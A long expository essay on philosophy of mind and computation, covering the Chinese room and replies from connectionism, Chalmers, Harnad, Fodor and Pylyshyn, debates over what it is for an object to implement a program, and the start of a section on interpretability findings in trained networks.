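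The computer scientist Michael Dyer thinks that a mind needs no particular physical process. In *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise* (1993), he defends the hypothesis that minds arise from how matter is organised. He thinks classical AI and connectionism differ mainly in the level of detail at which they copy that organisation. One symbol might stand for a whole statement in a classical program and for a single neuron in a connectionist one. Harnad replies that a computer can copy the organisation of a planetary system without anything moving, and asks why thought should be different from motion. Dyer could answer that motion is obviously physical, whereas they disagree about the nature of thought.

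### Searle's answer to Harnad

In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle says that Harnad has misunderstood the Chinese gym. Searle meant it to show that a system can copy a network's formal organisation without copying the brain's causal powers, not to answer the systems reply. He also thinks Harnad worries too much about how we could tell whether something has a mind. In his view, scientists who study the mind already know that people think and rocks do not, and their job is to explain how brains think.

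Searle then considers three answers to the question of what makes two networks the same. If they are the same because they perform the same computation, the Chinese room argument applies to them. If they are the same because they have the same formal pattern, whatever they are made of, the Chinese gym argument applies. If they must also share physical features such as voltage levels, Searle says connectionists are speculating about neurobiology rather than discussing computation.

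Searle uses cocaine to illustrate the problem. He says it interferes with the reabsorption of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger between neurons. (Cocaine also blocks the reabsorption of dopamine, which researchers think is more important for the high.) In the gym, messenger boys play the norepinephrine molecules and desks play the receptors. Wicked witches play the cocaine and push the boys away from the desks. Searle thinks nobody could seriously believe that the gym as a whole would then feel high.

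Harnad calls this a red herring, because connectionists use networks to model how the brain normally works, not how drugs affect it. This reply is weak. If the right organisation is enough for a mind, then changing that organisation should change what the mind feels, whatever causes the change. But the example does not help Searle much either, since it is likely to persuade only people who already doubted that the gym could feel anything. Others will not be surprised if the witches alter what it feels.

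Searle says it is "out of the question for empirical reasons" that a formal pattern in any medium could have the brain's powers. He cites no experiment that compares the same pattern in different media, and he admits that little is known about how the brain works. He again relies on the implausibility of the gym.

Searle's answer about physical features is more compatible with the Churchlands' position than its tone suggests. They wanted a massively parallel machine and expected research to settle which features of the brain it had to share. Searle agreed that whether a particular physical network has the right powers is a question for neurobiology. He objected to the networks of the time because nobody had designed them to reproduce those powers.

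## Subsymbolic computation and whether it escapes the argument

Churchland and Churchland accept that a network may learn to manipulate symbols by rules, as a child learns long division, but they see this as one skill among many rather than its basic way of working. They therefore think the Chinese room argument does not apply to networks. Searle agrees that he designed the argument with traditional AI in mind, but insists that it "applies to any computational system".

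### Two meanings of "symbol"

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, also defends networks but rejects this quick defense. He points out that people use "symbol" to mean two things. A *computational token* is the smallest item that a computation operates on, such as a 0 on a Turing machine's tape, and it need not stand for anything. A *representation* stands for something, or people interpret it as doing so.

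Searle's axiom 1, that programs are formal, is about tokens. A network's units and connections, each with a number attached, are tokens too. NETtalk multiplied and added such numbers without referring to what they meant. Searle can therefore apply his argument to networks, and the Churchlands need more than the claim that networks do not basically manipulate symbols to answer it.

The double meaning of "symbol" also causes trouble for Searle. Chalmers suspects that Searle's argument owes much of its appeal to the reasoning that computers only manipulate symbols, these symbols are meaningless, and so computers cannot understand. The symbols that computers manipulate are tokens. But a computer's representations may not be the same items as its tokens, and if those representations had meaning, the computer could still understand something.

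### Smolensky's hypothesis and Chalmers's criterion

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes how a system's tokens could be distinct from its representations. He contrasts beginners in physics, who consciously follow rules they have been taught, with experts, who often reach an answer by intuition. Cognitive scientists had usually assumed that experts follow similar rules unconsciously. Smolensky accepts that a conventional program is a good model of the beginner, but proposes a different model for intuition, perception, practised movement and fluent speech.

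His *subsymbolic hypothesis* has three parts. First, the state of the system at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and equations containing the connection weights determine how these numbers change. Second, ordinary concepts correspond to patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Third, a complete and exact description is generally possible only at the level of the units. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only roughly true, as the rule "add *-ed*" might be for a network that has learned the past tense.

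Smolensky presented this as a hypothesis and expected a serious test to be at least a decade away. He also thought it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level thinking.

Chalmers turns the hypothesis into a criterion by which a system is symbolic if its basic representations are also its computational tokens, and subsymbolic if the tokens lie at a lower level than the representations.

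By this criterion, a network with one unit for "elephant" and another for "grey", joined by a positive weight, is symbolic. It has the same kind of hardware as a network with distributed representations, but each unit is both a token and a representation. Smolensky rejects such networks as models of intuition for a different reason. Activity that spreads between associated concepts might explain why people name some words faster than others, but he thinks it is too simple to explain how they answer questions or judge grammar.

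A conventional computer can carry out subsymbolic computation. When it simulates a distributed network, the symbols in its program stand for activities and weights, not for concepts such as "elephant". So the computation was still subsymbolic when researchers ran their networks on serial machines, as they usually did.

Classical programs are symbolic, even though their symbols are made of smaller parts. In LISP, a language many AI researchers used, the basic items are named atoms such as ELEPHANT, and the computer stores each atom as a pattern of bits. The program always handles these bits together, and any other pattern would work equally well. Chalmers compares them to the letters of the word "chair", which do not contribute separately to its meaning. In a distributed network, by contrast, each unit has its own effect on the result. Chalmers adds that a system is truly subsymbolic only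 if nobody can redescribe it at a higher level as manipulating symbols. Researchers can find out whether a trained network meets this condition only by looking inside it.

The criterion also depends on what we take a system to represent. In their 1988 defence of the classical approach, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn object that Smolensky's "subsymbols" are also representations, but of smaller features. NETtalk's output units, for example, stood for features of sounds, so its output was symbolic at the level of features but subsymbolic at the level of whole sounds. Its hidden units are a better example for Chalmers, because nobody gave them meanings in advance.

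*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) uses the word "symbol" even more broadly. It counts a single unit as a symbol even if the unit designates nothing by itself, and so classifies an ordinary layered network as a hybrid symbol system. This is compatible with Chalmers's main claim that meaning could belong to the patterns even if the units have none.

### Exchanging elephants

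Chalmers thinks Searle's argument is most convincing when the symbols are atomic, with no internal structure that matters. Suppose a LISP program contains the expression (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) and a rule that elephants have trunks. If someone swaps the labels ELEPHANT and APPLE throughout, the program will still derive that Clyde has a trunk. Nothing about the token itself connects it with elephants. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who rejects Searle's main argument, also thought that tokens such as "hamburger" were meaningless in themselves.

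Chalmers argues that a distributed network would stop working properly if someone swapped its patterns for "elephant" and "dog", and that changing the weights to compensate would interfere with its other representations.

A network with two hidden units illustrates the problem. One unit comes on for animals and the other for large things, so an elephant produces the pattern 1, 1 and a house produces 0, 1. An output unit has to come on for animals only.

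| Thing | Original pattern | After exchanging elephant and house | After exchanging the two units with their connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| House | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Mouse | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Apple | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At first, the output unit only needs a positive weight from the first hidden unit. After the patterns for elephant and house are swapped, it has to come on for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but stay off for (1, 1) and (0, 0). A single weighted-sum unit cannot do this, so no choice of weights to the output unit will repair the network.

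Chalmers overstates the point a little, because a network with many hidden units and few concepts could often be repaired. But the repair would probably make it worse at handling new examples. A network that has learned about elephants and mice can give sensible answers about a cow if the cow's pattern resembles theirs. Chalmers considers this generalisation an important advantage of networks, since they represent similar things in similar ways. By contrast, the atomic symbols ELEPHANT and MOUSE are no more alike than ELEPHANT and APPLE.

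However, the last column of the table shows that a pattern has no fixed meaning either. If the two hidden units change places and keep all their connections, the network gives the same answers as before, but 0, 1 now represents a mouse instead of a house. The three NETtalk networks, which had different weights but similar groupings, support the same conclusion. A pattern's meaning depends on how it relates to the other patterns and to the rest of the network.

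Searle could say that these relations are only more syntax. Library shelf numbers have a similar structure. In the Dewey system, books about elephants are at 599.67 and books about rodents are at 599.35, much closer to each other than to books about houses at 728. The numbers reflect similarities in meaning, but nobody thinks the shelves understand those meanings. Chalmers could reply that a library does nothing with these similarities, whereas a network uses them to produce its answers. This difference makes networks more promising than shelves, but it does not show that they understand anything. Chalmers says only that distributed representations are more plausible candidates for having meaning than atomic symbols are.

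### Syntax at one level and meaning at another

Searle's axiom 3 is that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. Chalmers proposes a weaker version. He takes the original to imply that no system consisting entirely of rule-following can have mental contents, and he thinks the human brain refutes this. Whether a neuron fires depends on physical properties of the signals it receives, not on what those signals are about. The particles in the brain follow the laws of physics, yet people have thoughts with meanings.

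His revised axiom is that syntax at a certain level is never sufficient for semantics *at the same level*. Someone who learns to rearrange the words of a sentence by rule does not learn what those words mean. The rules apply to the words, and the words are also what is supposed to have meaning. The same is true of the characters in the Chinese room and the atoms in a LISP program. In a brain or a distributed network, the rules apply at a lower level than the concepts, so the revised axiom does not rule out meaning there.

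The example of the brain refutes the claim that nothing that runs a formal program can have thoughts. Searle makes the weaker claim that running a program isn't enough to produce them. He agrees that the brain runs a formal program, but thinks that it produces thoughts through its biochemistry. A brain could follow rules and have meanings without the rules producing the meanings, just as a chocolate knight can move according to the rules of chess without the rules making it sweet.

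Still, the example counts against the inference that a system cannot have meanings if its lowest level has none. This inference is especially tempting in the Chinese room because the man handles the Chinese characters themselves. If he worked through a distributed network by hand, most of his slips of paper would contain numbers such as 0.60, and he would not know which of them belonged to the pattern for "dog". Connectionists would not expect him to find any meaning in 0.60. Searle could say that the man still does not understand the Chinese questions and answers, which brings back the question of whether anything else in the room does.

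The revised axiom removes an obstacle but leaves open whether low-level rules can be sufficient for high-level meaning. Chalmers admits that how this could happen is "a mystery", but adds that it is just as mysterious in brains, where we know meaning occurs.

### How classical symbols might get meaning

One way defenders of classical AI can answer Chalmers is to say that symbols get meaning from their connection to the world, as Melnyk suggested for thoughts about Vienna. Chalmers replies that this is the wrong kind of meaning for answering Searle. Searle believes that a brain kept alive in a vat could have the same thoughts as a brain in a body, though in the vat most of them would be false. The meaning he has in mind must therefore come from inside the system.

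They might also point out that expressions have internal structure even if atoms do not. Chalmers agrees that (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) shows by its form that one item is an instance of another. But nothing in the expression makes it about elephants rather than apples, because it gets most of its meaning from its atoms.

This is a problem for some networks too. If each unit in a network stands for a feature, the units are both tokens and representations, and the revised axiom implies that manipulating them cannot give them meaning. A pattern of such units would be like an expression made of meaningless atoms. Chalmers's defence therefore works best for hidden units that do not individually stand for anything.

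Chalmers thinks the most promising classical reply is *functional-role semantics*, the view that symbols get their meaning from how they interact with each other. ELEPHANT is connected with TRUNK, GREY and ANIMAL, while APPLE has different connections. The meaning is then in the system rather than in the individual token. Chalmers considers this a coherent possibility, but he thinks it would require classical AI to give up the idea that single atoms designate things. He thinks it would be more natural to assign the meaning to the whole pattern of interactions, which has a rich structure, much like a pattern of activity in a network.

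Networks seem to need the same account, since swapping hidden units can change what a pattern represents without changing what the network does. The two approaches therefore differ less than Chalmers suggests. McCarthy's point about codes somewhat supports both, because very few interpretations will fit a large set of connections between symbols. But Searle would say that connecting meaningless items never gives them meaning. If he is right, this account helps neither networks nor classical programs, but if he is wrong, classical AI may not have needed rescuing.

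### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Chalmers argues that networks have a richer internal structure than classical symbols do. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue almost the opposite, that networks lack the structure thinking requires.

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two features. It can build complex representations out of simpler ones, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. Its processes also respond to this structure. For example, a classical machine might have a rule to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. Given "A and B", it writes "A", and the same rule works for expressions it has never encountered.

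Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this with a simple network that has one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A". Activity in the first causes activity in the second, so the network makes the same inference. However, the label "A and B" is only there for the reader, and the node does not contain the node for "A". The network would need another connection to get from "C and D" to "C". They argue that using a pattern of many units for each node would not help, because none of the pattern's parts has to be "A".

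They remark that changing the labels in a diagram of a network has no effect on the network, whereas changing the symbols in a classical machine changes its behaviour. Despite appearances, this is compatible with Chalmers's example of ELEPHANT and APPLE, because the two claims concern different changes. If "A and B" becomes "B and A", the classical machine writes "B" instead of "A", so it is sensitive to how its symbols are arranged, even though someone could consistently replace each symbol with another.

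Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is about *systematicity*. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought is systematic too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expect the same of animals, since it would be strange to find one that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but never one of a triangle larger than a square.

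In a classical theory, the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other. If each thought were a separate node, it would be a coincidence that people who can think one can always think the other.

McLaughlin (2009) states the resulting dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionists cannot explain systematic thought, they do not have an adequate theory of how the mind is organised. If they explain it by building a classical system out of a network, they do not have an alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks as an account of how the brain carries out classical processes, but psychologists would learn no more about the organisation of thought from such an account than from biochemistry.

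Chalmers counts a system as truly subsymbolic only if it cannot be redescribed as manipulating symbols. A network that merely carries out a classical program fails this condition, so the revised axiom applies to it. To escape Searle's argument, a network would have to produce systematic thought without carrying out such a program.

### Replies to the dilemma

Several connectionists tried to build networks that could represent structure without containing classical symbols. In Smolensky's *tensor product* method, each word and each role in a sentence has its own vector. The method multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in the vector for its role, then adds the results for all the words.

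Suppose John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1), while the role of the lover is (1, 1) and the role of the loved one is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" works out as follows:

John as lover: (1, 1, 2, 2)

The girl as loved: (3, −3, 1, −1)

Sum: (4, −2, 3, 1)

For "the girl loves John", the sum is (4, 2, 3, −1). The network can recover the lover from the first vector by averaging each pair of numbers. The average of 4 and −2 is 1, and the average of 3 and 1 is 2, which gives (1, 2), or John. Half the difference within each pair gives (3, 1), the girl. The network can therefore tell the two sentences apart, but no part of the vector is a symbol for John, because all four numbers depend on both people.

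Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the symbols for John and the girl are not really present in such a vector, so they cannot cause anything. If the network first had to extract them, it would be carrying out a classical process.

Chalmers cites experiments from 1990, including his own, as evidence that networks can handle structure. He used Jordan Pollack's method of training a network to compress a sentence and its grammatical structure into a single vector. He then trained another network to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the vector for its passive form, "Michael is loved by John", without first extracting the words. This also worked for sentences the network had not been trained on. This is good evidence against the claim that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are separately present. But the sentences were short and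 had a very small vocabulary, so the experiment does not show that networks could do the same for human language in general.

Some connectionists replied instead that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that a network can carry out a classical program, so at least some networks can represent structure. An argument that no network can represent structure must therefore be wrong, and Fodor and Pylyshyn need a separate reason to believe that only networks that carry out classical programs can.

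Others doubt that people are as systematic as the argument requires, or that classical systems are automatically systematic. A programmer could give a classical machine one symbol for John as a lover and an unrelated symbol for John as someone loved. The machine might then represent "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". The classical theory explains systematicity only if we also assume that the mind uses the same symbol in both places. A connectionist could similarly assume that the brain uses something like tensor products.

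Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that most networks of the 1980s had no good way of representing who did what to whom, and that distributing a representation over many units does not solve this by itself. They were too quick to conclude that only a classical system could do so. The dilemma also does not support classical AI against Searle, because an expression can have the symbols for John and the girl in the right places without those symbols meaning anything to the machine.

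### Symbol grounding

Harnad calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. He compares a symbol system to a Chinese dictionary whose definitions are all in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese could look up a word, then the words in its definition, and go on forever without finding out what any of them means. The symbols can be interpreted consistently, but only by people who already understand them. Harnad argues that thoughts cannot get their meanings from an outside interpreter, so at least some symbols must be connected to something other than symbols.

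In 1990 Harnad proposed a hybrid system in which networks connect symbols to the things they refer to, while the symbols provide the structure. When a person looks at a horse, her senses produce an *iconic representation*, a copy of the pattern of stimulation that keeps something of its shape. She can use icons to judge whether two things look alike, but to recognise a horse she needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things. He thought networks were well suited to learning these features from examples. The system then attaches a name to the category, and this name is a grounded symbol.

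After that, the system can learn new words from descriptions. If it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it sees. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad thought that a purely symbolic system lacks the connection to objects, while a purely connectionist one can connect names to objects but cannot combine them systematically. He therefore accepts both Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about structure and Searle's point about meaning.

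Searle replies that cameras would only give the man more symbols. Harnad thinks this reply fails for a robot that can do everything a person can do with real objects. If the man receives only the camera's output, he is not doing the work of the whole robot, so his failure to see anything proves nothing about the robot. If he does the camera's work himself by looking at the objects, he does see them. This is a good answer to Searle, but it shows only that the man's experience cannot settle whether the robot sees or understands anything.

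Harnad had only limited evidence that his proposal would work. Small networks had learned to divide a simple range of stimuli into categories, and came to represent stimuli in the same category as more alike and those in different categories as less alike, which also happens in human perception. Nobody knew whether networks could learn as many categories as people do. Words such as "goodness" are a harder problem, since good things do not look alike. Harnad answered that people may use complicated sensory features without being aware of them, and that a description can ground a word for something nobody could ever see, such as a "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anyone tries to observe it.

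Chalmers thinks Harnad makes the same mistake about symbols as Searle. Harnad concludes that no purely computational system can understand, because the symbols it manipulates are not grounded. Chalmers replies that these symbols are tokens, which do not need grounding if they are not supposed to mean anything. He would prefer to call the symbol grounding problem the *representation* grounding problem. He accepts that links to the world matter if we want to know which things a representation refers to. But he suggests that distributed patterns might be enough, without sensory icons, for the kind of meaning a brain in a vat could have.

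Chalmers's suggestion needs an explanation of why a pattern is about elephants rather than something else with the same structure. Harnad has the better answer, which is that elephants, and not the other thing, cause the pattern. But a causal link does not guarantee understanding, since a thermometer responds reliably to heat without understanding it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which is about how the vectors inside language models could refer to anything, argues that Harnad's proposal does not solve even the original problem for classical symbols.

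## What it takes for a brain or a machine to run a program

Searle and the Churchlands all call the brain a computer of some kind, but they mean different things by it. Some of the confusion arises because people use "runs a program" for three different relations between a program and a physical object.

A program can *simulate* an object. A weather program calculates tomorrow's winds, but the atmosphere does not carry out the program. An object can also *match* a program, meaning that its states correspond to the program's states and follow one another as the program's rules require. The tree of small units that sorts strings into even and odd matches a program, though it contains no written rules. Finally, an object can *store and obey* a program. An ordinary computer keeps its instructions in memory, reads them and follows them, so new instructions can turn it from a word processor into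 a chess player.

Searle grants that a program could simulate the brain, and he thinks this is enough to make the brain a computer in a trivial sense. He also says, in a parenthesis, that the brain instantiates a program, which is a claim that the brain matches a program, but he denies that this is what makes it think.

Churchland and Churchland are mainly concerned with whether the brain stores and obeys a program. They say that the brain computes very complicated functions, but that this does not imply that it is programmed or that its software is distinct from its hardware. A network learns a new function by changing its weights, which are part of its hardware. Their view is compatible with what Searle grants, since a brain could match a program without storing one.

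### The wall that runs WordStar

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle questions an assumption he had made in the Chinese room argument. He starts from the usual definition of a computer as a machine that manipulates 0s and 1s. Inside a home computer there are only voltages, and engineers treat one level as 0 and another as 1. They could use almost anything else. Block describes a version with cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls open a gate that someone counts as a 0 or a 1.

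Defenders of the computer model see nothing odd in the same program running on different materials, because a carburettor can also be made of brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons, whereas a computer only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1.

If labels are all it takes to run a program, everything is a digital computer. This is why Searle said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

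Searle thinks this result comes from a deeper problem, that syntax is "not intrinsic to physics". Leaves would photosynthesize even if nobody had ever studied them, but a voltage is a symbol only because someone uses it as one. He compares symbols to chairs. People might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but these would not function as chairs until somebody used them that way.

A desktop computer has a user to supply the interpretation, but a brain does not, unless we imagine a little person inside it who reads the results. Dennett had suggested replacing this inner reader with a team of simpler ones, and those with simpler ones still, until the last can only tell 0 from 1. Searle answers that someone must still interpret the events at the bottom level as 0s and 1s. He thinks scientists who say the visual system computes distance might as well say that a nail computes how far to go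 into a board.

This goes further than the Chinese room argument, in which Searle argued that a program cannot supply meaning but assumed there was a plain fact about which program a machine was running. He now says that this assumption was a mistake and that he should have seen the problem ten years earlier. He thinks the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, rather than that it is false.

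This is consistent with saying that the brain instantiates a program if "instantiates" means only that the brain contains a pattern that someone could describe as a program. Searle accepts that people could discover such a pattern in his brain, even one that matched the text editor on his computer. On that reading, his concession in the magazine amounts to very little, because walls and stomachs instantiate programs too.

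Searle can also use the new argument to attack strong AI without relying on the Chinese room. Whether someone is in pain does not depend on how other people describe her. If whether something is running a program does depend on how people describe it, then being in pain cannot consist in running a program.

### What the rock would have done

Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) replies to both. Putnam takes any object, divides its history into stages and labels the stages to fit a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates this with a rock that warms up in the morning sun.

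Suppose the machine that sorts strings into even and odd by length reads 0110, going through the states A, B, A, B, A. Meanwhile, the rock warms from 10 to 14 degrees, one degree at a time. If we count 10, 12 and 14 degrees as A, and 11 and 13 degrees as B, the rock goes through the same sequence of states, so it seems to have computed that 0110 has an even number of characters.

Chalmers objects that running a program also depends on what an object *would* do in other circumstances. The machine must switch states whenever it reads a character, but the table shows that the rock does not.

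| Circumstances | Machine | Rock |
|---|---|---|
| The string is 0110 and the sun shines | A, B, A, B, A | A, B, A, B, A |
| The string is 011 and the sun shines | A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B, A |
| The string is 0110, but clouds keep the rock at 11 degrees | A, B, A, B, A | A, B, B, B, B |

The rock warms up whatever the string is, and it stops warming when the sun goes behind a cloud. An electrical switch that flipped once for each character would follow the rules in all three cases.

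Copeland has a different objection to Putnam's method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The labels come after the fact, so whoever assigns them must already know what the program does. Searle would have to work out every step WordStar takes before he could read the program into the wall, so using the wall would save him no work.

Chalmers found that his own requirement was too weak for simple programs that take no input and have a finite number of states. He proved that any object with a reliable clock and a dial meets it for every such program. The clock provides a dependable series of states to label, and other dial settings provide further series to stand for the program's unused states. The requirement is harder to meet for programs with inputs, but a device with a dial and a record of all its inputs still meets it if it gives the right outputs. For example, a machine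 that always prints 0 would, with a recorder and a dial attached, count as running a program that checks whether a number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

Chalmers therefore requires an object to match a program part by part. The state of a real program is a long list of items, such as the contents of each memory cell. Each item must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program requires, whatever combination of states they are in. For the wall to run WordStar, one region would have to hold the first letter of a document and another the second. Changing the first region would have to change what the wall later sent to a printer.

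An object could still fake this in principle, but each of its parts would have to contain a record of all the others. A fake with three parts would triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that his definition should rule out even these fakes, and that he has not found the right way to do it.

Searle had expected replies of this kind. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably deal with the wall example but would not help, because a physical state is computational only if someone assigns it a role. This defence is not very convincing, because Chalmers's requirements concern regions, causes and what would happen in other circumstances, none of which depends on an observer. Searle may prefer to use "computation" only for patterns that somebody uses. Supporters of strong AI can accept that usage and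 still say that the pattern itself is enough for a mind.

Searle also argues that such a pattern explains nothing. He notes that his word processor simulates a typewriter, but nobody thinks typewriters work by running word processing programs. That is true, but a typewriter's levers do not match the program's steps part by part. If the parts of a brain did match a program in Chalmers's sense, the program would describe how those parts affect one another, and so would explain at least some of what the brain does.

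### Parts that do nothing

Chalmers accepts that every object runs some program, even if only a trivial one with a single state. Critics object that rocks then compute in the same sense as laptops, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chalmers finds this acceptable because a rock still does not run WordStar or any program complex enough to be a plausible basis for a mind.

Maudlin raises a more serious objection. Suppose a machine is conscious because it is running the right program, and someone blocks a connection that happens to be idle. Everything that actually happens in the machine stays the same. But the machine would now do the wrong thing in some other situation, so by Chalmers's standard it has stopped running the program. Maudlin finds it implausible that blocking an idle connection could change or end the machine's experience.

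In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) develops a similar objection. He argues that, for a limited time, any object open to outside influences goes through the same series of states as a program does on one particular run. He does not defend Putnam's stronger claim that every object runs every such program. If experience depends only on what actually happens, going through those states would be enough to give rocks experiences.

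Maudlin's argument is a difficulty for the view that running a program is enough for consciousness, and Chalmers says it needs a separate discussion. It is not a good objection to Chalmers's account of what it is to run a program, because whether a machine runs a program can depend on parts it isn't using, just as a calculator with a broken 9 key is broken even when nobody needs a 9.

### Computing without representing

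Many philosophers believe that a machine computes only if its states represent something. If they are right, and states represent things only when someone interprets them, then computation requires an observer, as Searle claims. Piccinini argues in *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) that computation does not require representation.

He defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce strings of digits from other strings of digits according to a general rule, though the result can also depend on the mechanism's internal state. He uses "function" as biologists do when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. Digits are states that reliably have either the same effect or different effects on the mechanism's parts. In a computer, two slightly different voltages near the level called 0 have the same effect on the next component, and a voltage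 near the level called 1 has a different effect. The digits need not stand for numbers or anything else.

Searle asks who sorts the events at the bottom level into 0s and 1s. The components do, by reacting to some differences in voltage and not to others. An observer can still swap the labels, so that a component that "outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1" is described as one that "outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0", but it reacts to voltages exactly as before. Piccinini treats different labels as different notations for the same computation.

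On this account, rocks do not compute because they have no function. Stomachs have a function, but they mix and break down bites of food largely regardless of the order in which they arrive, so the bites do not form a string. The account also allows for mistakes. A faulty calculator that gives 54 as the answer to 7 × 8 has miscalculated, whereas on an account like Chalmers's it has correctly computed some other function.

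Piccinini also distinguishes computing from executing a program. Some automatic looms execute programs but do not compute, because they perform the same operations whatever thread they receive. Most neural networks compute without executing a program, and a brain could do the same. The distinction therefore makes the Churchlands' position more precise.

Piccinini thinks that scientists can find out whether the brain computes only by studying how it works. His 2007 definition covers only digits, while the Churchlands emphasise that a neuron's firing rate varies continuously. His 2015 version includes continuous quantities and requires the process to be *medium-independent*, meaning that it responds only to certain differences in its materials, so other materials could do the same job.

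Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, thinks this makes the definition too broad. An ordinary door lock responds only to the heights along the edge of a key, in order, and not to the key's colour or material. Its function is to turn these heights into one of two results, locked or unlocked. By Piccinini's definition, the lock computes, and so do lawn sprinklers and bicycle gears. Piccinini could reply that a process is medium-independent only if its rules are defined without reference to any material, as a computer's are. But nobody has defined the brain's rules, so the brain would not count as computing.

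The lock does compare a series of heights with a fixed pattern, which is at least a very simple computation, so it is not such an embarrassing example. The sprinkler is harder to accept as a computer. Maley has shown that Piccinini draws the line between computers and other machines in the wrong place. But this does not support Searle's claim that a wall could count as running WordStar, because even a lock that computes one simple function is not running WordStar.

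In a 2024 book, Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose a stricter test, in which each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it corresponds to. The warm rock fails because its temperature carries too much information. At 12 degrees it must be at the third stage, whereas a machine in state A could be at the first, third or fifth. According to Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, they think neural computation can explain cognition, but consciousness probably also requires physical qualities that no computational description captures. Kersten finds their case for this a little hasty. Their view of consciousness is close to Searle's, although, unlike him, they believe computation is objective.

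### A network on an ordinary processor

When an ordinary computer simulates a neural network, the processor stores and executes a program. The program's instructions are to fetch an activity, multiply it by a weight and add the result to a total. The weights, like the inputs, are numbers that the program uses, not instructions.

In the small network with the hidden units Any and Both, the output unit comes on when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Setting the weight between Both and the output unit to 0 makes the output unit come on when at least one input is 1. The network then computes a different function, though the processor still follows the same instructions.

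The same machine can therefore be correctly described either as a processor doing arithmetic or as patterns of activity turning into new patterns. Chalmers allows for both descriptions, because a machine can run one program by running another. His rule that each part must have its own region causes a small problem, since computers often move numbers around in memory. He suggests that in such cases the machine directly runs a more complicated program, which is related to the simpler one purely mathematically.

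As Searle noted, the processor that simulates a network may be serial, but that does not mean the network runs the simulation program. Searle himself says that a typewriter does not simulate a computer just because a computer simulates a typewriter. The same network built from wires and resistors would contain no instructions for multiplying and adding.

A simulated network differs from the brain as the Churchlands describe it in that its weights can be copied to another computer. What it has learned is therefore separate from the hardware, much as software is.

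The network might still run a program of its own. NETtalk, for example, might have learned weights that make its activity match the steps of a rule such as "pronounce *c* like *s* before *e*, *i* or *y*, and like *k* elsewhere", or the rule might only roughly summarize its answers. Researchers could not tell which is true by listening to its pronunciation. Reading the code that simulates the network would not help either, because the code would be the same in both cases. They would have to find activity inside the network that corresponds to the steps of the rule, change it, and see whether the rest of the network responds as the rule requires.

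## What has been found inside trained networks: rules, symbols or neither

The Churchlands regarded symbol manipulation as a skill that a network might or might not learn. In 1990 researchers had few ways to tell which networks had learned it, beyond grouping the patterns of hidden-unit activity in small ones such as NETtalk. Interpretability researchers now examine trained networks, including large language models, in much more detail. They have found exact algorithms in some networks, something close to variables in others, and collections of partial shortcuts in still others.

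Researchers use a few basic methods to study trained networks. In *probing*, they train a small decoder to predict some fact from a network's activity. For example, a probe might use the activity of NETtalk's hidden units to predict whether the next letter is an *e*. Success shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it, so researchers also test what happens when they change the activity. In *patching*, they run a network on two inputs, copy some of the activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as expected. If NETtalk followed a rule about *c* before *e*, copying the right activity from "cent" into "cant" should change the *k* sound to an *s*. In *ablation*, they delete some activity and see what the network can no longer do. Tracing a *circuit* means combining such tests to work out how one part affects the next, from input to output.

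### Addition on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found one of the clearest examples of an exact algorithm in a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as hours on a clock start again after 12. The network first memorised its training examples and got new ones wrong. Much later in training, it began to get new ones right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

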